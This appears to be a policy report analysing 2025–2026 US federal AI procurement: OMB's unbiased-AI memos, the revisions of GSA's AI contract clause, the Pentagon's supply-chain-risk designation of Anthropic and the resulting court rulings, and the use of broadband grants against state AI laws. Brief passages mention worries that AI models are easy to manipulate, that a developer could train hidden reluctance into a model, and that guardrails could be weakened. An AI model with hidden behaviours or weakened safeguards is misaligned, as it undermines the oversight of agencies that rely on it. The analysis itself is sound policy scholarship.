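An agency that wants more assurance can ask how the developer trained the model, what hidden standing instructions it gave the model, which outputs its filters block, and how the model scored on tests of political bias. The agency can also ask about any training done abroad and any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal one. That wording covers states as well as foreign countries, so an agency could ask what a developer had changed to satisfy a Colorado or California law.

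These documents partly replace the ones OMB dropped in April. Agencies must now request a model card, which often describes safety tests, even for purchases far outside the high-impact category. But the additional questions must be directly relevant to the two principles. M-26-04 therefore gives an agency a reason to ask whether testers checked a model for political bias, but not whether they checked if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

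If a model breaks the principles, the agency must give the vendor a reasonable time to fix it before terminating the contract. The order directs agencies to write contracts so that the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of service after such a termination. OMB also told agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, to support termination for default. A whistleblower could cite the same label in a suit under the False Claims Act, although the Ninth Circuit held in its 2026 grants case that an agency cannot decide materiality in advance. A model card describing bias tests that never took place might be a false claim, though a biased answer would not itself be one.

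### Vague standards and free speech

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the aim of unbiased government AI but doubts that anyone can enforce these rules. Hickok argues that a duty to be truthful is unclear because an LLM reproduces patterns in its training data and has no mechanism for establishing facts. That goes too far, because testers can score a model's answers against known facts, and OMB lets agencies request accuracy scores. The objection is stronger for neutrality, because questions about abortion or immigration have no agreed answers. An agency would struggle to end a contract over one disputed answer to such a question.

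She also objects that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves. It set no minimum level of detail for model cards, so a vendor can satisfy the request with generalities. Her main example is xAI's model card for Grok 4.1, which does not mention the word "bias". M-25-22 partly answers her by giving agencies the right to test an LLM on their own data, but OMB did not require them to use that right to check for neutrality.

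Hickok is only partly right to complain that feedback goes to the vendor, which has an obvious conflict of interest, because agencies must also set up a process for their own staff to report biased answers. A member of the public who gets a false answer from an agency's chatbot has no similar guarantee that the agency will hear about it.

The free-speech problem, as in the 2013 Supreme Court case on the anti-prostitution pledge, is the effect on speech outside the contract. Trump's order told agencies to look at how developers build a model, and developers often sell much the same model to the public, so a company might have to change what its public chatbot says about politics to keep its federal customers. The order reduces this risk by telling OMB to let vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing, for example, the model's standing instructions. A developer can therefore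 argue that it may keep its views if it discloses them.

A second difficulty is that the order's only example of an "ideological dogma" is DEI, which would help a developer argue that the government is penalising one viewpoint. OMB left out "such as DEI" when it restated the principle, so contract terms that follow OMB's version would be easier to defend.

### Grok and the missing inventories

Most large developers already had federal contracts when OMB wrote M-26-04, and agencies have to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", or before they exercise an option to extend. Hickok calls this a massive loophole. In September 2025 xAI agreed to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, so its contract could run until about March 2027 without the terms. At that price, withholding payment would be no threat, so an agency could only put pressure on the company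 by ending the contract or threatening its future sales.

Grok was also an early test of whether the administration would enforce its own principles. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned OMB that the model had promoted a false story of "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told senators that selling the government a model that was not truth-seeking would bring "pretty harsh" repercussions. By late March 2026, according to Hickok, the administration had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok, which was available on a Defense Department platform open to more than three million people.

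Agencies were also slow to disclose what AI they used. Soon after Trump returned to office, the government removed the 2024 inventories from its AI website. OMB still required agencies to publish inventories every year, but the government had published no new ones by the November 2025 deadline. Some agencies had posted theirs by March 2026, though the combined list was still incomplete. The last full count, at the start of 2025, found 2,133 uses outside the military and intelligence agencies, and press reports suggested that the number might since have doubled. The new lists from the health and homeland security departments showed a large rise in uses of LLMs.

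Hickok published these findings nine days before agencies had to have the seven practices in place, so they cover only the period before the deadline. They do show that outsiders lacked a complete list of the systems that had to comply. An agency can avoid the practices by waiving them, deciding that a system is not high-impact, or calling it a pilot, so judging compliance requires counts of all three. However, M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish a summary of their pilots.

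Hickok also interviewed more than 20 public purchasing officials from different agencies and jurisdictions. All of them agreed that evaluations of AI should be independent and that agencies should deal with risks before they buy, while vendors are still competing for the contract. Their agreement suggests what purchasing officials want, but does not show how often they get it. M-25-22 requires agencies to test competing products before choosing one, but only "to the greatest extent practicable", so an official short of time or technical staff can decide that testing is not practicable.

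## AI terms in federal contracts, 2026

In 2025 memoranda, OMB told agencies what to ask of AI vendors but let the agencies write most of the contract wording. In 2026 GSA, which negotiates contracts for use across the government, drafted a standard AI clause and rewrote it twice after companies objected. The Defense Department told its officials to require vendors to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which develops Claude, insisted on two exceptions. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its staff to remove Claude from military systems.

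### The March draft of GSA's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) published the first version of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on March 6 as clause 552.239-7001 of the GSAR, its supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. It planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts for commercial products, in a routine update. The clause covered every GSA contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a phrase the agency did not define.

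A company would have had 30 days after winning a contract to disclose every AI system it used for the work. It would also have had to disclose whether anyone had adapted a system to comply with non-federal rules, which seem to include state AI laws.

The government would own whatever its staff entered and whatever the system produced, and the vendor could not use that material to train or improve any model. The vendor's employees could look at the data only when strictly necessary, and the vendor would have to log each time they did. When the contract ended, the vendor would have to delete the data and certify in writing that it had done so.

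In M-25-22, OMB told agencies to maximise their use of American AI, but GSA's draft banned foreign systems altogether, along with any component that a non-American entity had made, developed or controlled. Jenner & Block noted that the ban covered open-source components, so a company could not have sold GSA a product built on a Chinese open-weight model. GSA also adopted the unbiased AI principles and restored the description of DEI as an ideological dogma, which OMB had left out.

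Vendors had to report any confirmed or suspected security incident to CISA and the contracting officer within 72 hours, with daily updates until they resolved it. GSA borrowed its definition of an incident from federal information-security law, which covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system. That definition would probably have covered an automated assistant that deleted an agency's records without permission, but it would not have covered a chatbot that gave claimants dangerously wrong advice.

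The company that signed the contract was responsible for every other company whose AI it used, including developers with which it had no direct agreement. For example, a ten-person reseller could have been responsible for how Google or OpenAI handled government data.

The draft also gave the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, and the clause overrode any conflicting vendor terms. A week earlier, President Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon similar freedom. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* connects that order to the draft.

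The effect of this term would have depended on how a vendor limits its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit over the ban, describes three ways the company limits the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes customers accept a usage policy. GSA's draft would not have affected the training, because it did not require a vendor to retrain a model or change its weights. But a usage policy against mass surveillance would have had no force, and a vendor would probably have had to switch off a filter that blocked questions about nerve agents. An agency could have agreed to exceptions in a particular order but was not obliged to.

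### What companies asked GSA to change

In April the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of contractors, asked GSA to define "AI capabilities" and warned of reduced competition. It wanted the clause to apply only where a company sells an AI system as a priced product. Its proposal would have exempted incidental uses, such as AI built into office software, and supporting uses, such as tools that help a contractor's staff but do not produce the work the government pays for.

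GSA published a second version on June 17 that applied only where an LLM processes government data. It replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize the use of" LLMs under American control. It also dropped the any-lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals, and limited the government's licence to the work defined in the contract, according to Jenner & Block. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists other concessions, including that vendors may withhold trade secrets from the documents they must hand over, and that GSA must give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it terminates a contract for cause.

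However, the June version placed duties on more companies, covering every developer, operator, integrator and service provider in the LLM's supply chain, even those that had not signed the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). GSA held a public listening session in July and received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the unbiased AI principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

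GSA issued the third version at the end of September. The table compares the terms that changed most.

| Term | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | Version in force from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for "AI capabilities" | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| American AI | Foreign systems and components banned | Vendors must "maximize" use of LLMs under American control | Rules on origin remain, but contractors need not pass them down for fully open models or open-source components |
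| Political neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow the unbiased AI principles | Ban on building partisan judgments into a model | Reasonable efforts to make the model answer factual questions accurately |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Main contractor answers for all of them | Duties pass to all of them | Duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspending use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
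| Cost of removing the AI after termination for cause | Vendor pays reasonable costs if it broke the unbiased AI principles | Capped | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and GSA largely accepted this. The approach makes sense for a clause about protecting data, but a safety clause written this way would miss a developer whose model runs on a reseller's servers, because that developer handles no government data.

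GSA's exception for open models covers only fully open models, whose developers have published the architecture, weights, code and training data. Few developers publish all of these. Open-weight models, whose developers publish only the weights, do not qualify. The leading Chinese models are open-weight, so a vendor that builds on one is still subject to the rules on foreign control.

The contractors' association got much of what it wanted on scope. Unless the contracting officer decides otherwise, the clause does not cover AI that a contractor uses internally and neither delivers to the government nor lets officials access. But GSA expressly included document and productivity tools that contain an LLM. An office suite with an added chatbot, which was hard to classify under M-25-22, is therefore covered if the chatbot is a material feature and handles government data.

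GSA also protected records of how officials use a model, following a suggestion from Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University. If an agency suddenly asks a chatbot hundreds of questions about one country, the pattern could reveal its plans even if no single question does.

Some commenters welcomed the new version but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). The clause still takes precedence over a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict, but an ordinary usage policy should conflict with it less often because the ban on refusals was removed in June.

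### When the clause took effect

GSA's AI clause officially takes effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) also gives this date. Some reports call the clause effective immediately because GSA let contracting officers use it before then. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, adding the text on September 28 to a memorandum that its purchasing staff must follow in place of the old regulation. According to Will, the memorandum also lets officers add the clause to existing contracts at their discretion.

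A company has to comply with GSA's AI clause only once the clause is in a contract it has signed. For companies on the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA planned to add the clause in an update scheduled for November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A formal rulemaking with another round of comments is to follow, but GSA has not said when. Until then, GSA can rescind the clause without a rulemaking.

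A class deviation covers only the agency that issues it, but this one could affect much of the government. GSA intends to include the clause in the schedule and its other government-wide contracts, according to Alston & Bird, and other agencies buy through those contracts.

### Whether the clause requires safety testing

The clause does not require vendors to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The March draft did not require them to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or how it behaves when it works for hours without supervision. Neither Will's nor Wiley's account of the October text mentions such a requirement.

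The March draft asked vendors to check a model's answers regularly against verified facts. It also required them to hand over existing documents on request, such as system cards and descriptions of bias testing. A developer that had run no safety tests would have had nothing to hand over and would not have violated the clause.

Both the March and October versions give the government the right to run its own automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. The March draft also required vendors to supply the tools for this and let the government keep its test questions secret. An agency with enough skilled staff could use this right to look for dangerous capabilities. But the March draft limited the tests to the model "as deployed and configured for government users", so an agency could not have examined a more powerful model that the developer kept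 for itself.

One duty does concern the safety of the model itself. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails, increases its bias or makes it less truthful. This could alert an agency to an update that makes a chatbot easier to misuse. But GSA set no minimum level of safety, so a vendor whose guardrails were weak from the start would not have to report that weakness.

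The October version also requires contractors to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. This duty would not apply if a model caused serious harm without any violation.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

When Anthropic fell out with the Defense Department, intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The company had a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without human control. Anthropic could not enforce these bans technically, because it could neither see how the military used Claude nor shut the model down.

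In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that Claude could not yet be relied on for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that a promise to follow the law would not be enough to limit surveillance, because AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

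Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the law and the military should decide how the department uses its tools. On January 9, 2026, he ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto over the department.

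The department also worried that commanders might have to call a supplier during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its bans. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues more generally that the military faces uncertainty whenever the vendor of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful uses.

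This is a good reason for the department to choose another vendor but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a security threat, because the company had put both bans in writing and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to a competitor.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

At the same meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies to serve national defence, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that national defence could not do without it.

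Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

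Within days, GSA took Claude off the platform it runs for other agencies, and the Treasury, State and health departments began cutting off access. On March 3 Hegseth signed the formal designation, and his department's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Talks continued, and on March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here".

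### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law the department used | A 2010 provision on sabotage of national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Other actions in dispute | Trump's order to agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None |
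| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation for the time being | April 8: let the designation stand during the case |
| Main ruling | August 27: Anthropic won nearly every claim | September 25: the department won, 2 to 1 |

The department's main evidence in both courts was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He added that the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

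Judge Lin found no basis for the sabotage theory. Anthropic had presented evidence, which the government did not contradict, that it cannot reach or change a model once the military has installed it. The company can only supply a new model, which the department tests before use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin traced the department's remaining claim, that it could not trust Anthropic, to the company's public criticism. The department could still worry that a developer might train a hidden reluctance into its next model, but that worry applies to every AI vendor.

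Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had punished it without giving it a chance to respond. She held that the *Umbehr* balancing test for contractors' speech did not apply and that Anthropic would win even if it did. She also found that the 2010 law covers sabotage by an adversary, which Anthropic was not, and did not give Hegseth the power to bar contractors from all dealings with the company.

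The D.C. Circuit had shown more deference to the department from the start. In April, it refused to pause the designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the department could have stopped buying Claude without applying a label that harmed the company's reputation, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

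In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for treating its own or its contractors' continued use of Claude as a national security risk under the 2018 act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He held that Hegseth had not violated the act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

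The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different statutes and Lin was also considering Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban. But both courts considered much the same reasons from Michael. Lin asked whether the evidence supported those reasons, while the D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to the secretary's right to make the judgment. If the majority's view prevails, a defence secretary could probably exclude a vendor for insisting on safety limits. A later secretary might use the same power against a developer that refused safety tests.

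On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not given the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split panel and a conflicting ruling in California both make a rehearing more likely.

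### A buyer can also ask for fewer limits

The Defense Department used federal purchasing to try to make Anthropic remove two safety limits, although AI policy discussions usually treat purchasing as a way to make developers more careful. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit said that Anthropic's refusal prompted the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

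The lawsuits concern how severely the department may punish a vendor that refuses its terms. Nobody disputes that the department may buy from someone else, and Lin acknowledged this in the ruling. Even if Anthropic wins every appeal, Hegseth can require "any lawful use" in every AI contract and reject developers that do not agree. GSA's retreat in June does not change this, because GSA's clause does not govern the Defense Department's own contracts.

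Competition strengthens the department's position. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the protections OpenAI said it had obtained as "safety theater". If one developer keeps a limit and its rivals do not, the military can turn to a rival for the prohibited use, and the limit protects nobody from it.

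Anthropic kept both bans, but it told the D.C. Circuit that it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, partly because other companies feared for their own military business. A smaller developer that depended on federal contracts might well have given in. Anthropic also had unusually wide support, with briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and four technology trade associations.

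The government has not treated Anthropic consistently either. In April, while the government was defending the designation in court, agencies began working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. At the start of September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

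On October 27, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic to offer federal agencies 40 percent off Claude, priced by the amount of text processed, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). At the start of December 2026, civilian agencies could buy Claude at a discount, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling still allowed the Defense Department to bar it from military systems and from contractors' work on those systems.

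## Broadband grants used against state AI laws, 2025–2026

In 2025 the White House and its allies in Congress tried to use grants to stop states from regulating AI, much as the Defense Department used its contracts to press a developer to drop safety limits. They chose the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, divided the money among 56 states and territories in June 2023. Two years later, the states had not yet committed any of it to the companies that would build the networks, so the federal government could still try to change the terms.

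### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws would probably have failed that test, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a funding condition. His revised version added $500 million to the BEAD broadband grant program and asked states to pause AI regulation in return.

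The pause covered any state law that "limits, restricts, or otherwise regulates" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the term "automated decision systems" extended to ordinary statistical modelling. The pause would probably have covered a state law requiring insurers to test the software that decides claims.

Cruz maintained that the condition applied only to the new $500 million, a sum equal to 1.2 percent of the original fund. Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, argued that it exposed all $42.45 billion. Her argument depended on how several clauses worked together:

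1. NTIA would gain a new power to take back money it had already committed to a state.
2. No state could commit money under "this section" until it certified that it would pause its AI laws. The section in question was the whole BEAD statute.
3. The freeze covered payments to subgrantees, the companies that receive a share of a state's grant. No state had made such commitments yet, so the freeze would catch everything.
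4. Any money that NTIA took back and reissued would carry the AI condition, and money taken from a state that refused could go only to states that had accepted.

Cantwell used the example of Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. If the new $500 million had been divided in the same proportions as the old money, Utah would have received about $3.7 million. By Cruz's account, Utah would have been choosing between its AI law and that $3.7 million, but by Cantwell's, it could have lost the $317 million, about 1 percent of a year's state budget, even if it never asked for the new money.

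Bullock takes a middle position, reading the final drafts as putting existing BEAD money at risk only for states that chose to accept part of the $500 million. If he is right, Utah could have kept its law and its $317 million by turning down the extra money. But a state official would have had to risk hundreds of millions of dollars on his being right, and one sentence limiting the condition to the new appropriation would have removed the doubt. The Supreme Court requires grant conditions to be clear so that states don't face this kind of uncertainty.

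Cruz then agreed on a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that shortened the pause to five years and exempted some laws, including those on children's online safety. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision from the bill. Cruz also voted to strike it, so fewer senators opposed the idea of a pause than the vote suggests.

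### How $21 billion came to be left over

Under President Biden, NTIA had preferred fibre-optic cable and attached labour and climate terms to the grants. In June 2025, while the Senate was debating the moratorium, it dropped those terms, opened the competition to satellite and fixed wireless companies, and told every state to choose its subgrantees again. It also cancelled the final plans it had approved for Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada.

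The new bids were much cheaper. By September 2026 the program was due to spend about $18.2 billion connecting 3.79 million homes and businesses. NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026) puts the cost of building networks in California at $1.415 billion, which leaves $449 million of the state's $1.864 billion allocation.

States had planned to spend this money on digital skills courses, devices for poor households and better maps, which are called non-deployment uses because they do not build networks. NTIA withdrew its approval for these uses in June 2025 and held back the unspent money, about $21 billion nationally. Officials began to describe it as savings for taxpayers. In December, 164 state legislators replied in a letter that Congress had required the money to reach the states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *164 State Lawmakers Urge Release of Billions in Obligated BEAD Funds*.

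This pool of broadband grants appealed to anyone who wanted leverage over states because it was large, every state had a claim on part of it, and NTIA had not yet settled the terms for releasing it.

### The order of December 11, 2025

President Trump signed an order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones within 90 days. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The order did not cancel any state laws, which a president cannot do by order.

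Section 5 tied federal funding to the list in two ways. Section 5(a) gave the Commerce Department the same 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to issue a notice on who could receive the remaining BEAD money. The notice had to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also had to explain how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens broadband.

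Section 5(b) covered every other agency. Each had to review its discretionary grants, in consultation with David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, and decide whether it could refuse them to states whose AI laws conflicted with the order. If a state already had such a law, an agency could consider accepting a binding promise not to enforce it while the grant lasted. The state could then keep the law on its books and receive the money, but the companies it regulated would face no enforcement for several years.

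Bullock points out that, unlike the failed bill, the order was not authorised by Congress and put existing money at risk for any state with a disfavoured law, including states that asked for nothing new. Trump in effect adopted something like the threat that Cantwell had found in Cruz's bill, limited to the unspent half of the program.

AI safety laws were a likely target. A leaked November draft had criticised California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety protocols, and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculation. The signed version criticised only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock lowered his estimate that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". He thought the same of New York's RAISE Act, a similar law.

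The order told officials drafting a proposed federal statute to leave state child-safety laws alone, but this instruction did not apply to section 5. An agency could therefore refuse a grant because of a state law on chatbots for children, though Bullock notes that some conservative commentators thought this unrealistic.

### Does the broadband statute allow it?

Under the BEAD statute, a formula fixes each state's share according to how many of its homes and businesses lack service, with an adjustment for places where building is expensive. The state then sends NTIA a plan. NTIA must decide whether the proposed use of the money is in the public interest, serves the purposes of the act, and falls within six permitted uses. If a state does not use its whole share, NTIA must redistribute the rest to other states by the same formula.

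The administration based section 5(a) on the approval step. Its theory is that AI services need fast networks, so state laws that hold back AI reduce demand for the networks that BEAD pays for. On this theory, a plan from such a state may not serve the act's purposes. The sixth permitted use, which covers any use that the head of NTIA finds necessary to advance the program's goals, gives the theory some further support.

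McGrail, who works for the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety and used to advise the deputy commerce secretary, makes three objections to this theory. The statute refers to "the use of funds proposed", which means the state's spending plan and not its other laws. NTIA could reject a plan that costs too much or serves the wrong places, but excluding a state entirely would override the formula that Congress chose. The theory also has no limit, since it would let NTIA punish states for restricting cryptocurrency, which also runs on the internet.

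The sixth permitted use lets the head of NTIA add to the things that BEAD money may buy, but a state's AI law is not a purchase. The phrase "public interest" helps the administration more, because agencies have long read such words broadly. In August 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit read a similar phrase narrowly in a case about conditions on housing grants, which favours the states. That ruling would not bind a court hearing a BEAD case, however, since the statute sends all such cases to the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

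### A narrow route into court

The statute limits that court to an unusually narrow review, requiring it to uphold NTIA's decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or comparable misconduct. Another provision exempts BEAD from the Administrative Procedure Act, so states would lack one of the three grounds on which they defeated the transportation department's immigration condition.

States could reply that a decision beyond NTIA's powers is not a decision under the statute, so the special standard does not apply. Judges sometimes accept this argument, but in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court stressed how narrow the exception is. States could also bring constitutional claims, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring them.

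The second reply may matter more, because it would let a state make its best statutory argument as a constitutional one. Grant conditions must be clear from the statute, and the BEAD statute never mentions AI. Even if a judge could not consider whether NTIA had exceeded the statute, the judge could still consider whether a governor reading it in 2021 would have known that the money depended on the state's AI laws. Both questions would usually have the same answer.

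The administration can answer that each state would see the AI condition before accepting the remaining money. But states could argue that NTIA was changing the terms of a bargain already under way, because they had received their allocations in 2023 and many had approval for initial plans that included non-deployment uses.

### Relatedness and coercion

A condition must also relate to the program it is attached to. Bullock finds the link between AI laws and broadband hard to take seriously, since requiring AI companies to publish information would not noticeably affect anyone's ability to lay cable. BEAD also exists for places where building a network costs too much for companies to do it unaided, so a fall in demand for AI services would matter little there. Still, courts have enforced this requirement weakly, and a judge who had already accepted the administration's reading of the statute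 would probably accept this link too.

States would have a harder time proving coercion. McGrail estimates that West Virginia's non-deployment money is roughly $570 million, or about 2.8 percent of the state's $20.4 billion budget. This is among the highest shares of any state and falls between the threat the Supreme Court upheld in the drinking-age case and the one it struck down in the Medicaid case.

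| | Money at risk | Share of one year's budget | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota, drinking age (upheld) | 5 percent of certain highway funds | Less than 0.5 percent | Every year |
| California, BEAD non-deployment funds | $449 million | Less than 0.2 percent | Once |
| West Virginia, BEAD non-deployment funds | About $570 million | About 2.8 percent | Once |
| States in the Medicaid case (struck down) | All federal Medicaid funds | More than 10 percent | Every year |

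The 2.8 percent figure overstates West Virginia's case, because the BEAD money comes only once. Spread over five years, it would be about 0.6 percent of the budget a year, close to the level that the Supreme Court called mild encouragement. Bullock thinks the threat is arguably coercive, but these figures favour McGrail's argument. The states could also repeat Chief Justice Roberts's objection to using an existing program to force a change elsewhere, but that objection has never succeeded at the Supreme Court unless a large sum was at stake.

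The threat is still greater for some states than for others. West Virginia's non-deployment money comes to about $320 per resident, compared with about $11 in California.

### The discretionary grants

Section 5(b) could in principle reach much more money. Bullock estimates that discretionary grants make up more than a quarter of the about one trillion dollars that Washington gives state and local governments each year. That figure is based on the budget definition of "discretionary", so agencies could deny only the smaller part that they award by choice.

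Even for that part, the answer would depend on how much discretion each grant's statute gives the agency. A few grants may have a real connection to technology policy, but most do not. States could challenge AI conditions on those grants with the arguments that defeated the immigration conditions. For grants other than BEAD, they could also bring claims under the Administrative Procedure Act.

The order gave agencies no deadline for finishing these reviews. An agency could therefore leave the threat in place for years without naming a grant, and a state would have no decision to challenge in court.

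### The guidance that did not arrive

On March 6, 2026, five days before the deadline, NTIA administrator Arielle Roth announced that the guidance on non-deployment funds would be late. She said NTIA needed time to review comments and make sure the money was spent well, according to Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*. The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws was due the same day as the guidance. It is unclear whether the department ever issued a final list, but a list alone could not have cost a state any broadband money, because section 5(a) depends on NTIA's notice.

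The delay held up money for every state, including those with no AI laws. Some of the pressure on NTIA came from Republicans. Senators Deb Fischer of Nebraska, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Susan Collins of Maine wrote to the agency in March asking it to spend more on building networks. In June, Roth told a House subcommittee that guidance on about $20 billion would come "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026).

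NTIA's September 3 notice opened a new round of construction grants for homes and businesses that had no service and had missed the first round, for example because federal coverage maps had changed. Other uses of the money would be covered in "subsequent guidance", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Neither that article nor Broadband Breakfast's coverage mentions state AI laws. The order's penalty applied only to non-deployment funds, so it would not have covered a new round of construction grants anyway.

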